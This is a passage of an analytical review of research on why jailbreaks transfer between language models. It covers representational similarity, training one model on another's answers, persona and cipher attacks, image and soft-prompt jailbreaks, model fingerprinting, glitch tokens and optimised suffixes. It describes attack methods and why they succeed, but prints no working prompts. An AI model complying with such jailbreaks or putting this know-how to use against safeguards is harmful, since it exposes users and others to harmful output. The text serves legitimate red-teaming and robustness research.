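strength = average score of the ten replies

success = highest score among the ten replies

If three of ten replies score 0.8 and the other seven are refusals that score 0, the strength is 0.24 and the success is 0.8. A jailbreak counts as successful on the target if its success is at least 0.5, so one harmful answer in ten is enough. A prompt that gets such an answer 7% of the time would pass about half the time.

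Ten replies are still too few to detect rare failures. A prompt that works once in 1,000 attempts would fail all ten times in 99% of tests. Angell (2026) said in a February talk that ten was "nowhere near enough", although most jailbreak studies use fewer.

### Measuring similarity on harmless prompts

To compare two models' representations, Angell and colleagues gave both models the same 10,000 harmless prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions. They recorded each model's activations at the last token of each prompt, four fifths of the way through the model's layers. For each model, they then built a graph by linking each prompt to the 100 others with the closest activations.

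A small example has four prompts, each linked only to its nearest neighbour:

| Prompt | Nearest neighbour in model 1 | Nearest neighbour in model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Boil an egg | Make an omelette | Make an omelette |
| Make an omelette | Boil an egg | Boil an egg |
| Name the capital of Spain | Describe Spanish food | Describe Spanish food |
| Describe Spanish food | Make an omelette | Name the capital of Spain |

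Model 1 groups Spanish food with cooking, and model 2 groups it with Spain. The similarity is

similarity = links in both graphs / links in at least one graph = 3/5 = 0.6

Huh and colleagues used a measure of this kind to test the platonic representation hypothesis. It can compare two models with different tokenisers and different numbers of dimensions. Rotating or rescaling a model's activations doesn't affect it, because it depends only on which inputs are neighbours.

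With 100 links per prompt, a similarity of 0.28 means that two models share about 44 of a prompt's 100 neighbours on average, and 0.42 means about 59. If the neighbours were random, the models would share one, for a similarity of 0.005. Values above 0.5 were rare in the study, but even the less similar pairs scored far above chance.

### Whether similar models break on the same prompts

For each pair of models, Angell and colleagues measured how well a jailbreak's strength on the source model predicts whether it succeeds on the target. They used AUROC, which is the probability that a jailbreak that succeeds on the target is stronger on the source than one that fails on the target. A value of 0.5 means that strength on the source predicts success no better than chance, and 1 means that it separates successes from failures perfectly. Unlike a transfer rate, AUROC doesn't rise merely because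 the target is easy to break.

AUROC tended to be higher for more similar pairs of models. No highly similar pair had a low AUROC, though some dissimilar pairs had a high one. The preprint calls similarity a strong predictor of transfer, but Angell said in his talk it "loosely correlates" with transfer and might be a proxy for something else.

Some of the high values among dissimilar pairs may come from differences between the attacks. Suppose half the prompts use an attack that breaks the target 40% of the time and half use one that breaks it 5% of the time. If every prompt using the first attack also has a higher strength on the source than every prompt using the second, the AUROC is 0.75, even if the models have nothing else in common. Subtracting the overall effects of template and request, as Chang and colleagues did, would reduce this problem.

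The relation was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. Angell and colleagues take this as a sign that it strengthens with scale, but only six of the models are that large, and three of those are 70-billion-parameter Llamas. The preprint counts 380 pairs of models but averages the two directions of transfer, so only 190 pairs are distinct, including 15 among the six large models.

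Model family is a serious confounder for the whole comparison. The plot in Angell's talk showed that pairs from the same family were more similar than pairs from different families. As with Wertheizer and colleagues' study, other features that related models share could also make them vulnerable to the same prompts. A correlation across all 190 pairs could therefore appear even if similarity had no effect on transfer between unrelated models.

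The choice of layer may also make the relation between similarity and transfer look stronger than it is. Angell and colleagues measured similarity four fifths of the way through each model because similarity at that depth predicted transfer best. Choosing the depth using the same data tends to raise the correlation, although we can't tell by how much.

An audience member at the talk raised a different objection, that a Llama model before and after refusal training would represent harmless prompts almost identically but refuse very different requests. Angell replied that harmless prompts make the test harder, so finding a correlation with them is a stronger result. That is a fair answer for the 20 models he studied, which all had safety training. Still, similar representations of harmless prompts can't guarantee similar refusals, and Meade and colleagues' easily broken imitation of Llama 2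 chat is close to a real example.

### Training one model on another's harmless answers

To test whether similarity causes transfer, Angell and colleagues made pairs of models more similar. They chose a "teacher" and a "student" from different families and trained the student only on the teacher's answers to harmless instructions.

The preprint gives 52,000 harmless answers per student. The researchers added 5,120 refusals that the student itself had written before the training, because training on the harmless answers alone would have destroyed much of its tendency to refuse. (In his talk, Angell gave smaller numbers, about 5,000 answers and 500 refusals.)

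They did this with three pairs:

| Teacher | Student | Change in similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.28 to 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | up by 0.10 to 0.12 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.2 3B | up by 0.10 to 0.12 |

By contrast, training a small Llama on a larger Llama's answers hardly changed their similarity, perhaps because they already had so much in common.

The student's training set included the 10,000 Alpaca prompts used to measure similarity. Similarity might have risen less on prompts that the student hadn't trained on.

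Transfer from student to teacher also rose in all three pairs. For the fixed set of 10,329 prompts, Angell called the gains "a little bit marginal", though they were larger for the pair with the biggest models. The researchers also optimised new suffixes on each student before and after its training, and those from the trained students transferred better in every pair. The gain was marginal for the smallest models, but Angell put the relative gain for larger ones at almost 50% or more.

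Only the student was trained, so the teacher was exactly as vulnerable to each of the fixed prompts as before. The average success on the teacher could rise only because a different set of these prompts now worked well on the student.

This can happen because the student becomes vulnerable to prompts that already break the teacher, or because it starts to resist prompts that the teacher resists. Suppose 100 prompts work on the student and 40 of them also work on the teacher. If the student then learns to resist 20 of the other 60, transfer rises from 40% to 50% (40 of 80), although neither model has a new weakness.

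One attack asks the model to play an amoral character. Its average strength on Qwen 2.5 7B was initially almost 0.9, while Llama 3.1 8B mostly resisted it. After Qwen was trained on Llama's harmless answers, it became much safer against the attack. Angell presented this as an interesting example and warned against drawing strong conclusions from it.

Either change makes the two models agree more, so the experiment is still evidence that training on harmless answers can increase agreement on jailbreaks. But it doesn't establish the preprint's suggestion that the student mainly picks up the teacher's weaknesses.

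The suffix experiment avoids this ambiguity because the suffixes themselves are different after training, but it has another. If training made the student harder to break, the suffixes that still worked on it might be stronger against any model, including the teacher. Testing them on a third model would show whether the gain was specific to the teacher.

A second useful control would be to train the same student on a different teacher's answers and then measure transfer to the original teacher. Someone at the talk asked whether the student became safer because of this teacher or would have done so after any further training. Angell said the evidence couldn't distinguish between the two explanations.

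It is also unclear whether greater similarity caused the rise in transfer. Training a student on another model's answers changes the student's style, knowledge and caution as well as its representations. In the preprint, similarity jumped early in training and then levelled off, but transfer didn't follow the same curve. Angell and colleagues suggest this is because they measured similarity at only one layer, while transfer depends on the whole model. That is possible, but the mismatch would also be expected if something else contributed to the rise in transfer.

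### Persona prompts and ciphers

Angell and colleagues also report that persona jailbreaks transfer far more often than cipher jailbreaks. In a persona jailbreak, the attacker asks the model to play a character or puts a harmful request in a respectable context. In a cipher jailbreak, the attacker disguises the wording, for instance by removing the vowels. The researchers argue that persona jailbreaks work through representations that models share, while cipher jailbreaks depend on the quirks of individual models.

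This fits the idea that models agree less on prompts further from the training distribution. Persona prompts are mostly fluent text, and the web is full of fiction, scripts and role play, so models have trained on plenty of similar writing even if a particular persona prompt is very rare. Encoded text is much less common, especially as a question followed by an answer. Differences between tokenisers should also matter more for ciphers than for fluent text.

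Ciphers would transfer less often than personas even if distance from ordinary text had no effect on agreement between models, because ciphers succeed less often overall. Angell described persona prompts as probably the most successful type of attack. To show that models agree more on personas, one would have to compare each transfer rate with the target model's base success rate for that type of attack.

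Whether a jailbreak transfers also depends on the models' ability. A model has to decode a cipher before it can give a harmful answer, and the judge gives little credit for an answer to a misunderstood question. In an example from the talk, a model partly understood a request written without vowels and gave harmless general advice. A cipher that works on a 70-billion-parameter model might therefore fail on a 500-million-parameter one because the smaller model can't read it.

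Even persona prompts often fail to transfer. According to Angell, the amoral-character attack worked very well on only three to six of the 20 models. He recalled that these included Qwen 2.5 7B and all of Google's Gemma 2 models. If he remembered correctly, overall similarity between models can't easily explain the result, because this Qwen model shared the weakness with the Gemma 2 models but not with most other Qwen models.

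Agreement between models depends on more than a prompt's distance from ordinary text. The garbled gardening questions that Melamed and colleagues found using Vicuna look much stranger than a persona prompt, yet several other chat models answered them correctly. Those questions kept some recognisable words, which ciphers often remove. A better test would check whether transfer falls as perplexity rises across the 33 attacks, after correcting for each attack's base rate and for whether the target model can decode it.

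### A common mechanism within one model

Jailbreaks that look very different may affect a model in similar ways. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) extracted a vector from a model's activations on one type of jailbreak and used it to weaken other types, even ones with quite different meanings. They also found evidence that effective jailbreaks noticeably reduce the model's internal signal that a prompt is harmful.

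This suggests how a persona prompt could transfer between models whose representations of text differ in geometry. If a story makes a dangerous request look like an innocent one, it may do so for any model that interprets the story in a similar way. With a cipher, how harmful the request looks would depend on how much of it each model can decode.

The vector is weaker evidence for a common mechanism if it works by making the model more likely to refuse everything, because that would weaken all jailbreaks, however they worked. The evidence is stronger if the model still answers harmless requests normally.

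Angell was less sure that all jailbreaks have the same cause. He said nonsense suffixes might work by interfering with a model's refusal direction, but doubted that this explained persona prompts. The two views are compatible, because different processes inside a model could all weaken its signal of harm. But Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery's result concerns different attacks on one model, so it doesn't establish that any prompt will have the same effect on two models.

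### Relatives and independently trained models

Low loss does not guarantee the correlation that Angell and colleagues found. Two models could predict ordinary text equally well, and even place ordinary prompts near the same neighbours, yet respond differently to every persona prompt. The most similar pairs among these 20 models did not differ in this way. Something that shapes how the models handle harmless instructions also seems to shape how they handle jailbreaks.

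That common cause could be shared ancestry. Of the 190 pairs, 57 are of models from the same family, and these tend to be the most similar. A correlation among the other 133 pairs alone would be much better evidence that independently developed models agree than a correlation across all 190.

The training experiment uses models from different families, but it links them by training a Qwen model on 52,000 of Gemma's answers. The Qwen model's behaviour then partly derives from Gemma's. Two models that developed similar representations independently would have no such link, so they might not share weaknesses.

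*One Leak Away* (2025) offers some related support, also from models with a common ancestor. Its experiments used probes of a pretrained model's internal representations to predict which jailbreaks would transfer to fine-tuned versions of that model. For Llama 2 7B chat, probes of the middle or later layers were right about 75% of the time or more on a fine-tuned version left out of their training. This shows that the representations contain information about transfer, but these models start with nearly all their parameters in common.

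*Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* proposes a competing explanation, in which text jailbreaks transfer because models share the same text input. In this explanation, similar internal geometry isn't necessary for text jailbreaks to transfer, but it matters for attacks that act on the representations directly.

Chang and colleagues' models share an architecture and safety examples, so they would be well suited to testing whether similarity predicts transfer when models don't differ by family. Researchers could use harmless prompts to measure the similarity of every pair of models from separate training runs, then check whether more of the same jailbreaks worked on both models in the more similar pairs. A positive result would be hard to attribute to a common developer or to one model learning from another's answers.

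## Attacks and prompts that work on one model only

Some inputs strongly affect one model but barely affect others. Ciphers and optimised suffixes often fail to transfer between models, but images fail most consistently.

### Image jailbreaks

Most open vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, have three parts. A vision encoder turns the picture into vectors, a small network called a projector converts these into vectors like those the language model uses for words, and the language model processes them together with the user's text.

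In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested more than 40 vision-language models. They adjusted an image's pixels until a model answered harmful requests that came with it. Each image worked with many different requests on the model it was optimised on, but had little or no effect on any other model, even one with the same vision encoder or language model. Images optimised on eight models at once worked on all eight but on none outside the group.

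Schaeffer and colleagues then tested near copies of the source model, which started from the same parameters and differed in one detail of training. Claude 3 Opus scored how harmful and helpful the answers were, and the source model's answers scored about 87.5%.

| How the target's training differed | Score without the attack | Score with the source's image |
|---|---|---|
| Additional training data | about 15% | 40% to 60% |
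| Three passes through the data instead of one | about 30% | about 40% |
| Two training stages instead of one | not given | no transfer |

An image optimised to attack eight nearly identical models worked almost as well on a ninth as a direct attack on that model would, except when the ninth was the two-stage model.

Schaeffer and colleagues don't claim that these failures show transfer is impossible, and *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an average success rate of 32.26% on commercial models.

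Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, studied Chameleon, a family of models from Meta that turns each image into 1,024 tokens and has no separate projector. Images optimised on the 7-billion-parameter version worked on that version for up to 72.5% of 80 new requests. They never worked on the 30-billion-parameter version. On LLaVA-1.6, which has a different design, they worked for 10.0% of requests, one request more than the 8.8% that succeeded without an attack. Text suffixes from the same source model did better than the images on LLaVA-1.6 in two of three tests, with success rates of 7.5%, 21.3% and 41.3%.

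This evidence is weaker than it looks because the larger Chameleon refused nearly everything. Even the text suffixes worked on at most five of the 80 requests. The image search also used a shortcut around the step that turns images into tokens. The 72.5% comes from a version of the shortcut whose images, in a related test, never worked when the source model processed them normally, so they may have had no effect to transfer. A second version is a better test because its images still worked 47.5% of the time under normal processing. Those images didn't transfer either.

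### Changing the input and changing the internal vectors

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why text attacks often transfer when image attacks don't. It starts with two networks that compute the same function but represent their inputs differently.

The first network turns an input x into a representation φ(x), a list of H numbers, and outputs the dot product w·φ(x), where w is a fixed vector. For any invertible matrix Q, a second network can use

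representation: Q⁻¹φ(x)

output vector: Qᵀw

The matrices cancel, so the second network's output is also w·φ(x). Any change to the input therefore has the same effect on both networks, and an attack on the input transfers perfectly.

An attack can also add a vector δ directly to the representation. The output then changes by

w·δ in the first network

w·(Qδ) in the second

Two networks usually represent the same input differently. Suppose one represents an input as (2, 5) and outputs the first number, while the other represents it as (5, 2) and outputs the second, so both output 2. Adding 1 to the first number in each list raises the first network's output to 3 but leaves the second's at 2.

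Gupta and colleagues also work out what happens if Q is a random rotation, possibly with a reflection. For a δ of fixed length, the most damaging choice against the first network points along w. The share of its effect that carries over is

R = w·(Qw) / ‖w‖²

This is the cosine of the angle between w and a random direction. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so R is usually close to zero. It is as likely to be negative as positive, which means that half the time the attack pushes the second network the wrong way. Ignoring the sign, the average size of R is about

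√(2/(πH))

For H = 4,096, a common size in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this is 0.012, so on average the attack's effect on the second network is about 1.2% of its effect on the first.

Under Gupta and colleagues' formula, the average size of the effect halves when the number of dimensions, H, quadruples. This is a much slower decline than the exponential one they describe. The chance of a large transferred effect does fall exponentially with H. At 4,096 dimensions, the chance that R exceeds 0.1 in either direction is at most about three in a billion.

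Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks can differ by more than a rotation. The example still proves that an attack on internal vectors can fail to transfer between two models that respond identically to every input.

### Soft prompts

A soft prompt is a set of learned vectors that researchers feed into a language model in place of word vectors. The vectors need not correspond to any words, so nobody could type them. Gupta and colleagues optimised soft prompts of 80 vectors to break eight language models, then tried each one on other models with vectors of the same length. Most did not increase harmful answers on those other models. The results varied a lot between repeats even on the source models, which limits what we can conclude from the failures.

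Soft prompts did transfer among 13 versions of one Llama model, made by fine-tuning it on three datasets and saving it at intervals. Many worked as well on the other versions as on the one they were trained on.

To compare representations, the researchers gave pairs of models 100 passages of web text and calculated two scores. Cosine similarity compares the two models' vectors for the same passage directly, so it falls if one model's vectors are a rotated copy of the other's. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the two models' patterns of similarity between passages, so rotation doesn't affect it.

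| Pair of models | Cosine similarity | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned versions of one model | above 0.9 | above 0.99 |
| Independently developed models | below 0.05 | from about 0.4 to 0.99 |

Some independent models therefore seem to arrange passages in nearly the same pattern but in different coordinates, much like the two networks in the algebra. A soft prompt trained on one of these models would probably fail on another.

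The failure of soft prompts to transfer between models is poor evidence that the models respond differently to text. Two models could give identical replies to every possible text, and soft prompts would still fail to transfer between them if their internal coordinates differed.

The original version of the paper says aligned representations are one condition that allows these attacks to transfer, and that there may be others. A revised version, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, calls alignment "the key mechanism". Results from the fine-tuned models can't establish this, because those models have aligned representations but also share nearly all their parameters.

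### What failed image transfer shows

Gupta and colleagues treat an image attack as an attack on internal vectors, because each model's projector turns the same picture into different vectors. In their measurements, no pair of models had similar image vectors just after the projector. When they skipped the vision encoder and projector and optimised those vectors directly against the language model, the attacks did transfer. This suggests that those two components blocked the transfer of ordinary image jailbreaks.

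If two complete vision-language models computed the same function of picture and text, an image jailbreak would transfer perfectly between them, even if their projectors differed. So when a jailbreak fails to transfer, the two models must respond differently to that picture. We can infer little from this about how the language models inside them would respond to the same text.

Chameleon is harder to explain this way because it turns images into tokens much as it does text. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the two Chameleon models may still represent images differently, but they did not test this.

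### Text attacks and the assumption of similar functions

Gupta and colleagues also tested text suffixes on 16 vision-language models, without giving them any images. They optimised each suffix on two models and tried it on the other 14. Success rates ranged from 0% to 100%, even for a single suffix. Transfer seemed stronger between models built on the same language model, but sharing a vision encoder made little or no difference. Some of the high rates therefore come from models closely related to those used for optimisation. The models' refusals may also have been easy to break, since earlier work suggests that turning a language model into a vision-language model can undo some of its safety training.

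The algebra guarantees that text attacks transfer between identical functions. To apply this result to real models, which aren't identical, Gupta and colleagues assume that networks trained on similar data with similar losses learn similar functions. The agreement bound supports this assumption for ordinary text, but it doesn't determine whether the models behave similarly on a suffix that almost never occurs in training.

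The assumption held fairly well in the paper's experiments on ten image classifiers. Pixel changes that fooled some of the networks fooled the others at a similar or slightly lower rate. However, the networks differed only in their random seed, so they were much more alike than chatbots from different companies.

The results on text suffixes show that the assumption can also fail. If a suffix always works on one model and never on another, the two models don't compute similar functions on prompts that contain it. The account explains why text attacks can transfer without aligned representations, but not why two models should respond similarly to a strange suffix.

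### Prompts built to identify a model

Companies sometimes want to know whether somebody else's chatbot secretly runs on their model. One way to check, called fingerprinting, is to build a prompt that gets a particular reply from their model and different replies from all others.

Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues (2024), in *TRAP*, adapted the search that Zou and colleagues had used for jailbreaks. Their prompt asks for a random string of digits, followed by a suffix optimised to make one model answer with a number chosen in advance. The request is harmless, so refusals play almost no part. For four-digit numbers, with 100 suffixes per model and ten replies to each, the results were:

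| Model the suffixes were built for | Gave the chosen number | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat | 95.2% | 0.20% |
| Guanaco 7B | 100% | 0.01% |
| Vicuna 7B | 97.0% | 0.01% |

The false positive rate is how often other models gave the chosen number, with a minimum of one in 10,000, the rate for a random guess. The researchers tested nine other models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two versions of Claude. When a suffix worked on a 7-billion-parameter model, the 13-billion-parameter version of that model never gave the chosen number.

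Without a suffix, Vicuna 7B, Vicuna 13B and Guanaco 13B always answered "1234" when asked for a random string of four digits. However, an optimised suffix could reliably make the two Vicuna models answer differently.

The suffixes were this specific partly because Gubri and colleagues excluded digits and 445 words associated with numbers from the search. Without any exclusions, the false positive rate for suffixes built for Llama 2 was 3.82% instead of 0.13%. When they excluded only digits, one suffix contained fragments of number words that resembled 4713, and Guanaco 13B consistently answered with that number. Recognisable words helped the prompt work on other models, as they did with the garbled gardening questions.

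Nearly the same search can produce suffixes that work on several companies' chatbots or on only one model. Zou and colleagues optimised on several models at once and aimed for any reply that agreed to the request. Gubri and colleagues mostly optimised on one model, ran the search for three times as many steps and aimed for one specific number out of 10,000. When Gubri and colleagues optimised suffixes on Vicuna 7B and Guanaco 7B together, the suffixes produced the chosen number 84.8% of the time on Vicuna and 81.8% on Guanaco.

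The search's success rate shows that suffixes on which the models disagree are easy to find. It doesn't measure how often models disagree on strange prompts in general, because the search selects for disagreement.

A small difference between models can be enough for a fingerprint. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) builds prompts that make a model favour one word only slightly over another, so a second model with almost the same probabilities can favour the other word.

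### Identifying models from ordinary replies

Models can also be identified without a strange prompt. *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* (2024) used a simple classifier based on short sequences in ordinary text. On one dataset, the classifier scored 0.936 for ChatGPT and 0.920 for Claude.

Two models can be close on every token and still be easy to tell apart over a long text, because the small KL divergence at each token adds up.

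Short replies to chosen questions give less evidence of which model wrote them. *LLMmap* (2024) asks a model a few questions chosen to bring out differences between models and passes the answers to a classifier. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) reran LLMmap with eight questions on 22 models derived from others, to test whether it could identify each one's parent. LLMmap ranked the right parent first for five models and in the top three for 11. *AdaptPrint* (2026), which bases later questions on the model's earlier answers, reports better results than previous methods.

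Models trained on the same data can still be told apart by the text they write. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, controlled the training conditions and found that a difference in model size, optimiser settings or just the random seed could be enough.

### Random tokens and the starting parameters

Strings of random tokens test behaviour outside the training distribution more directly, because nobody selects them for their effect on a particular model. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) first gave such strings to untrained networks.

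Untrained networks often favoured the same few tokens after different random strings. In a network with 1.2 billion parameters, one token was the most probable after 10.2% of random strings of 1,024 tokens. An even choice from the network's vocabulary of about 50,000 would have given 0.002%. With a different random seed, the network favoured a different token. The effect was far weaker in a small Llama-style network, where no token was the most probable after more than 0.1% of strings.

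Li and colleagues report that these preferences persist through training, and use them to distinguish models that had the same training but started from different random parameters. Evidently, a model with low loss on ordinary text can still respond to nonsense in ways that depend on its starting parameters.

A trace that identifies a model can still matter little in practice. In Chang and colleagues' jailbreak study, starting two training runs from the same parameters had no detectable effect on how similarly the resulting models responded to jailbreaks.

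### Glitch tokens

A prompt can also contain a token that the model hardly ever saw in training. Developers usually build the tokeniser separately from the model, often on different text. A username that appears thousands of times in the tokeniser's text can become a single token, yet almost never appear in the model's training text. Such tokens, called glitch tokens, can make a model write garbled or unrelated text.

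In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) searched open models for these tokens. They used each model's parameters to pick the 2% of tokens that looked least trained, then tested each token with prompts that would normally make the model repeat it. They counted a token as under-trained if the model always gave it a probability below 1%. Such tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary.

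Models with the same tokeniser could have very different numbers of them:

| Tokeniser | Model | Under-trained tokens confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | 67 of 999 tested |
| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | 103 of 999 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J 6B | 200 of 999 |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B | 10 of 993 |
| GPT-NeoX | Pythia 6.7B | 14 of 993 |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo 7B | 178 of 993 |

GPT-NeoX and Pythia trained on the Pile, the same text used to build the GPT-NeoX tokeniser, so few of the tokeniser's tokens were rare in their training data. OLMo used this tokeniser but trained on other text, and had more than ten times as many under-trained tokens. The best-known glitch token, "SolidGoldMagikarp", failed the test in GPT-J and Phi-2 but was not among the confirmed tokens in GPT-2.

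For OLMo, whose training data is public, Land and Bartolo compared these results with how often each token occurred in training. The parameter-based measures closely followed these counts and also predicted which tokens the model couldn't repeat. This pattern is consistent with the e/w limit but doesn't follow from it.

Models with the same tokeniser also share many glitch tokens. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o mishandled many of the tokens that were under-trained in open models with a related tokeniser. Shared failures can also suggest that one model was derived from another. A Mistral model available only through the company's servers couldn't repeat strings that are typically under-trained in Llama 2, which fits other signs that it was derived from Llama 2. But two models that both fail to repeat a token may write quite different things in its place.

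Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks a model's parameters slightly at each training step. In models with separate vectors for reading and writing tokens, weight decay can shrink the input vector of a token that never occurs in training almost to zero. Without weight decay, the vector stays at its random starting value. In GPT-NeoX and Pythia, weight decay affects only the parameters that a training step uses, so the vectors of unused tokens don't shrink to zero. An unused token's input vector has no effect on the training loss, but it can change how the model responds when a user types the token.

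## What can be inferred from transfer

The suffixes that worked on several companies' chatbots in 2023 are the best-known evidence that language models agree on text unlike anything in their training data. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. A suffix found by search practically never occurs in training text, so low loss doesn't determine how a model responds to it.
2. Suffixes found on one model succeed on another more often than they would if the two models' responses were unrelated.
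3. If two models' responses to such strings are related, the models agree beyond what their loss guarantees.
4. Therefore, some models agree beyond what their loss guarantees.

The conclusion follows, and the second premise seems to be true of some pairs of models. But transfer is weak evidence for the much stronger claim that good language models have all converged on nearly the same function and would respond alike to almost any string, because transfer could have several other causes.

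### Five explanations of transfer

If good models have converged on one function, suffixes should transfer in both directions between any two of them, whoever trained them. Transfer should increase as models improve, and the models should also respond similarly to harmless nonsense. Prompts that affect only one model should be very hard to find. Gubri and colleagues found such prompts easily when they built model fingerprints, so the convergence can't be complete, but it could be partial.

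Another explanation is overlapping training text. Models trained on the same web pages may have learned the same odd associations, for instance between a scrap of code and the text that usually follows it. Transfer should then be higher between models whose training text overlaps more, and low between models trained on unrelated text, even if both are excellent. Zou and colleagues similarly write that some transfer may be expected between models trained on similar sources.

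A developer may also have trained one model on another's outputs. If so, transfer should be high between those two models but not unusually high to a third company's model. In an experiment by Angell and colleagues, student models trained on a teacher model's harmless answers came to share more jailbreaks with it, which gives this explanation some direct support.

Similar safety training could have the same effect. If developers use similar examples of refusals, their models may learn to recognise harmful requests by the same signs, and a suffix that obscures those signs would work on all of them. These models could still respond differently to nonsense attached to a harmless request.

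Finally, refusals may be so fragile that almost any odd input breaks them. If so, random strings should work about as well as optimised ones, and success should depend on how weak the target is, whichever model the suffix came from. This can't fully explain the results for Claude Instant 1, because one of Zou and colleagues' suffixes worked on it far more often than the other two. Ball and colleagues also found that the least successful suffixes barely moved a model's activations away from its refusal direction, while the most successful ones moved them a lot, so nonsense alone is evidently not enough to break a refusal.

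Several of these explanations could be true at once.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that unrelated nonsense suffixes get the target model to comply 1% of the time, and suffixes found on the source model do so 20% of the time. If the two models' responses were independent, the source's suffixes would also work 1% of the time. Each success is therefore 20 times as likely if the models have something relevant in common:

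likelihood ratio = 0.20 / 0.01 = 20

Generic fragility loses by the same factor, because the unrelated suffixes already measure it.

But convergence, overlapping text, training on outputs and similar safety training may all predict the 20% equally well. Suppose that before the test we give independence (including generic fragility) a probability of 50%, and each of the other four explanations 12.5%. After one success, the weights are

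independence: 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005

each of the other four: 0.125 × 0.20 = 0.025

The weights add up to 0.105, so independence falls to 4.8% and each of the others rises to 23.8%. Convergence becomes more likely only because independence becomes less likely. More results of the same kind could never raise the probability of convergence above 25%.

To separate the four explanations, we need a test on which their predictions differ. One option is to attack a target model that was never trained on outputs from the source model or the source's teacher. If convergence still predicts a 20% success rate and training on outputs predicts 2%, a single success favours convergence over training on outputs by ten to one.

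Results from one suffix on many requests aren't separate tests of whether two models are related, because a suffix that happens to suit the target might work on many requests at once. If one suffix succeeds on 20 of 100 requests, multiplying the ratios for all 100 results gives odds of about 4 × 10^18 to one against independence, which overstates the evidence. A test of whether the models are related needs many suffixes as well as many requests.

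Zou and colleagues compared their suffixes with the request alone and with a plain instruction to agree, but not with unrelated nonsense. We therefore can't calculate from their results how many times more effective the suffixes are than nonsense.

### Selection, coarse scoring and missing failures

Some suffix searches select for transfer directly. Zou and colleagues optimised each of their transferred suffixes on two or four models at once and kept the string with the lowest loss.

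Suppose that one in 1,000 of the strings that break a given model also breaks most other models, and the rest work on that model alone. A search on one model would nearly always find a string that works only there, while a search on four models would have to find one of the shared strings. The transfer rate could rise from about 0.1% to nearly 100% even though the models were no more alike. Transfer of suffixes found by searching on several models shows that shared strings exist, but it doesn't measure how often models respond alike to nonsense.

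If models had no weaknesses in common, a suffix selected to work on four of them would still fail on a fifth, so selection alone can't produce transfer. The target model remains a fair test as long as nobody uses it to choose the suffix. Zou and colleagues note that suffixes from a shorter search sometimes transferred better, but a researcher who decided when to stop by checking the attack's success rate on the target would also be using the target to choose the suffix.

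A jailbreak test also records only whether the model complied, which is at most one bit (0.69 nats) of information about its reply. By comparison, 100 tokens of ordinary text carry about 180 nats, at an estimated 1.82 nats per token. Two models could both comply with replies that have nothing else in common. Even matching first words would be weak evidence of similarity, because the attack prompt is optimized to produce a reply that opens by accepting the request and restating it.

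Researchers have more reason to publish a suffix that transfers than one that doesn't, so published transfer rates are probably too high. Readers who see only a successful suffix can't tell how unusual it is. In an appendix, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that Arditi and colleagues optimised 100 suffixes, each for one harmful request, and found one in particular that worked on a wide range of requests to Qwen 1.8B chat. They would have preferred to study more suffixes and models, but had difficulty finding suffixes that worked across requests and transferred between models.

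The loss argument also does not match what jailbreak tests measure, because the agreement bound applies to pretrained models, but models learn to refuse in later training. *Snare* (2026) describes a defence that adds a small trained component to a model. Suffixes that worked well on the original models failed on the defended versions, although each defended model had the same pretraining as its original. The designers built the component to stop such attacks, so ordinary safety training may have less effect. Still, if later training can remove transfer between models with identical pretraining, it could presumably also create transfer between models with different pretraining.

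### Vicuna's training on ChatGPT's replies

Vicuna was a source model for every suffix in Zou and colleagues' transfer test, and its developers had trained it on ChatGPT's replies. Zou and colleagues say in their abstract that the higher success rate on GPT models is "potentially owing to" this training. They also call Vicuna "in some sense a distilled version of ChatGPT-3.5", and say that attacks on image models often transfer much better between distilled models than between independent ones. They therefore warn that the low rates on GPT-4 and Claude 2 may not show that newer models are more robust, because those models may be less closely related to Vicuna.

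The results for suffixes found on Vicuna alone fit this explanation only partly. The better of the two succeeded on 34.3% of requests to GPT-3.5, 34.5% to GPT-4, 31.7% to PaLM-2 and 2.6% to Claude Instant 1. We would expect the gap between the OpenAI models and Claude. GPT-4's rate is less of a problem for the explanation than it looks, because GPT-4 answered more of the requests than GPT-3.5 even without a suffix. PaLM-2's rate is harder to explain because the model came from a different company, though its responses were scored more generously, which may account for the result. The suffix found using Guanaco as well as Vicuna also did far better on Claude Instant 1, though Zou and colleagues mention no link between Guanaco and Claude.

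They suggest testing the idea by distilling other chatbots, such as Claude and GPT-4, in the same way and seeing whether attacks on the originals improve. They also report that suffixes optimised on LLaMA models trained on Claude's outputs had the highest average success on a group of commercial models. But the explanation predicts a gain on Claude in particular, and an average over several targets can't show that, because these suffixes might just have been stronger against all of them.

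Melamed and colleagues also used Vicuna to find the garbled prompts that Gemini and Claude could interpret. Some of the best evidence that different companies' models agree therefore comes from prompts tailored to a model trained on ChatGPT's outputs.

### Shared fragile features in image classifiers

Transfer puzzled image recognition researchers before chatbots existed. An adversarial example is a picture altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier mislabel it. Other classifiers often mislabel the same pictures, including classifiers with a different architecture and different training photos.

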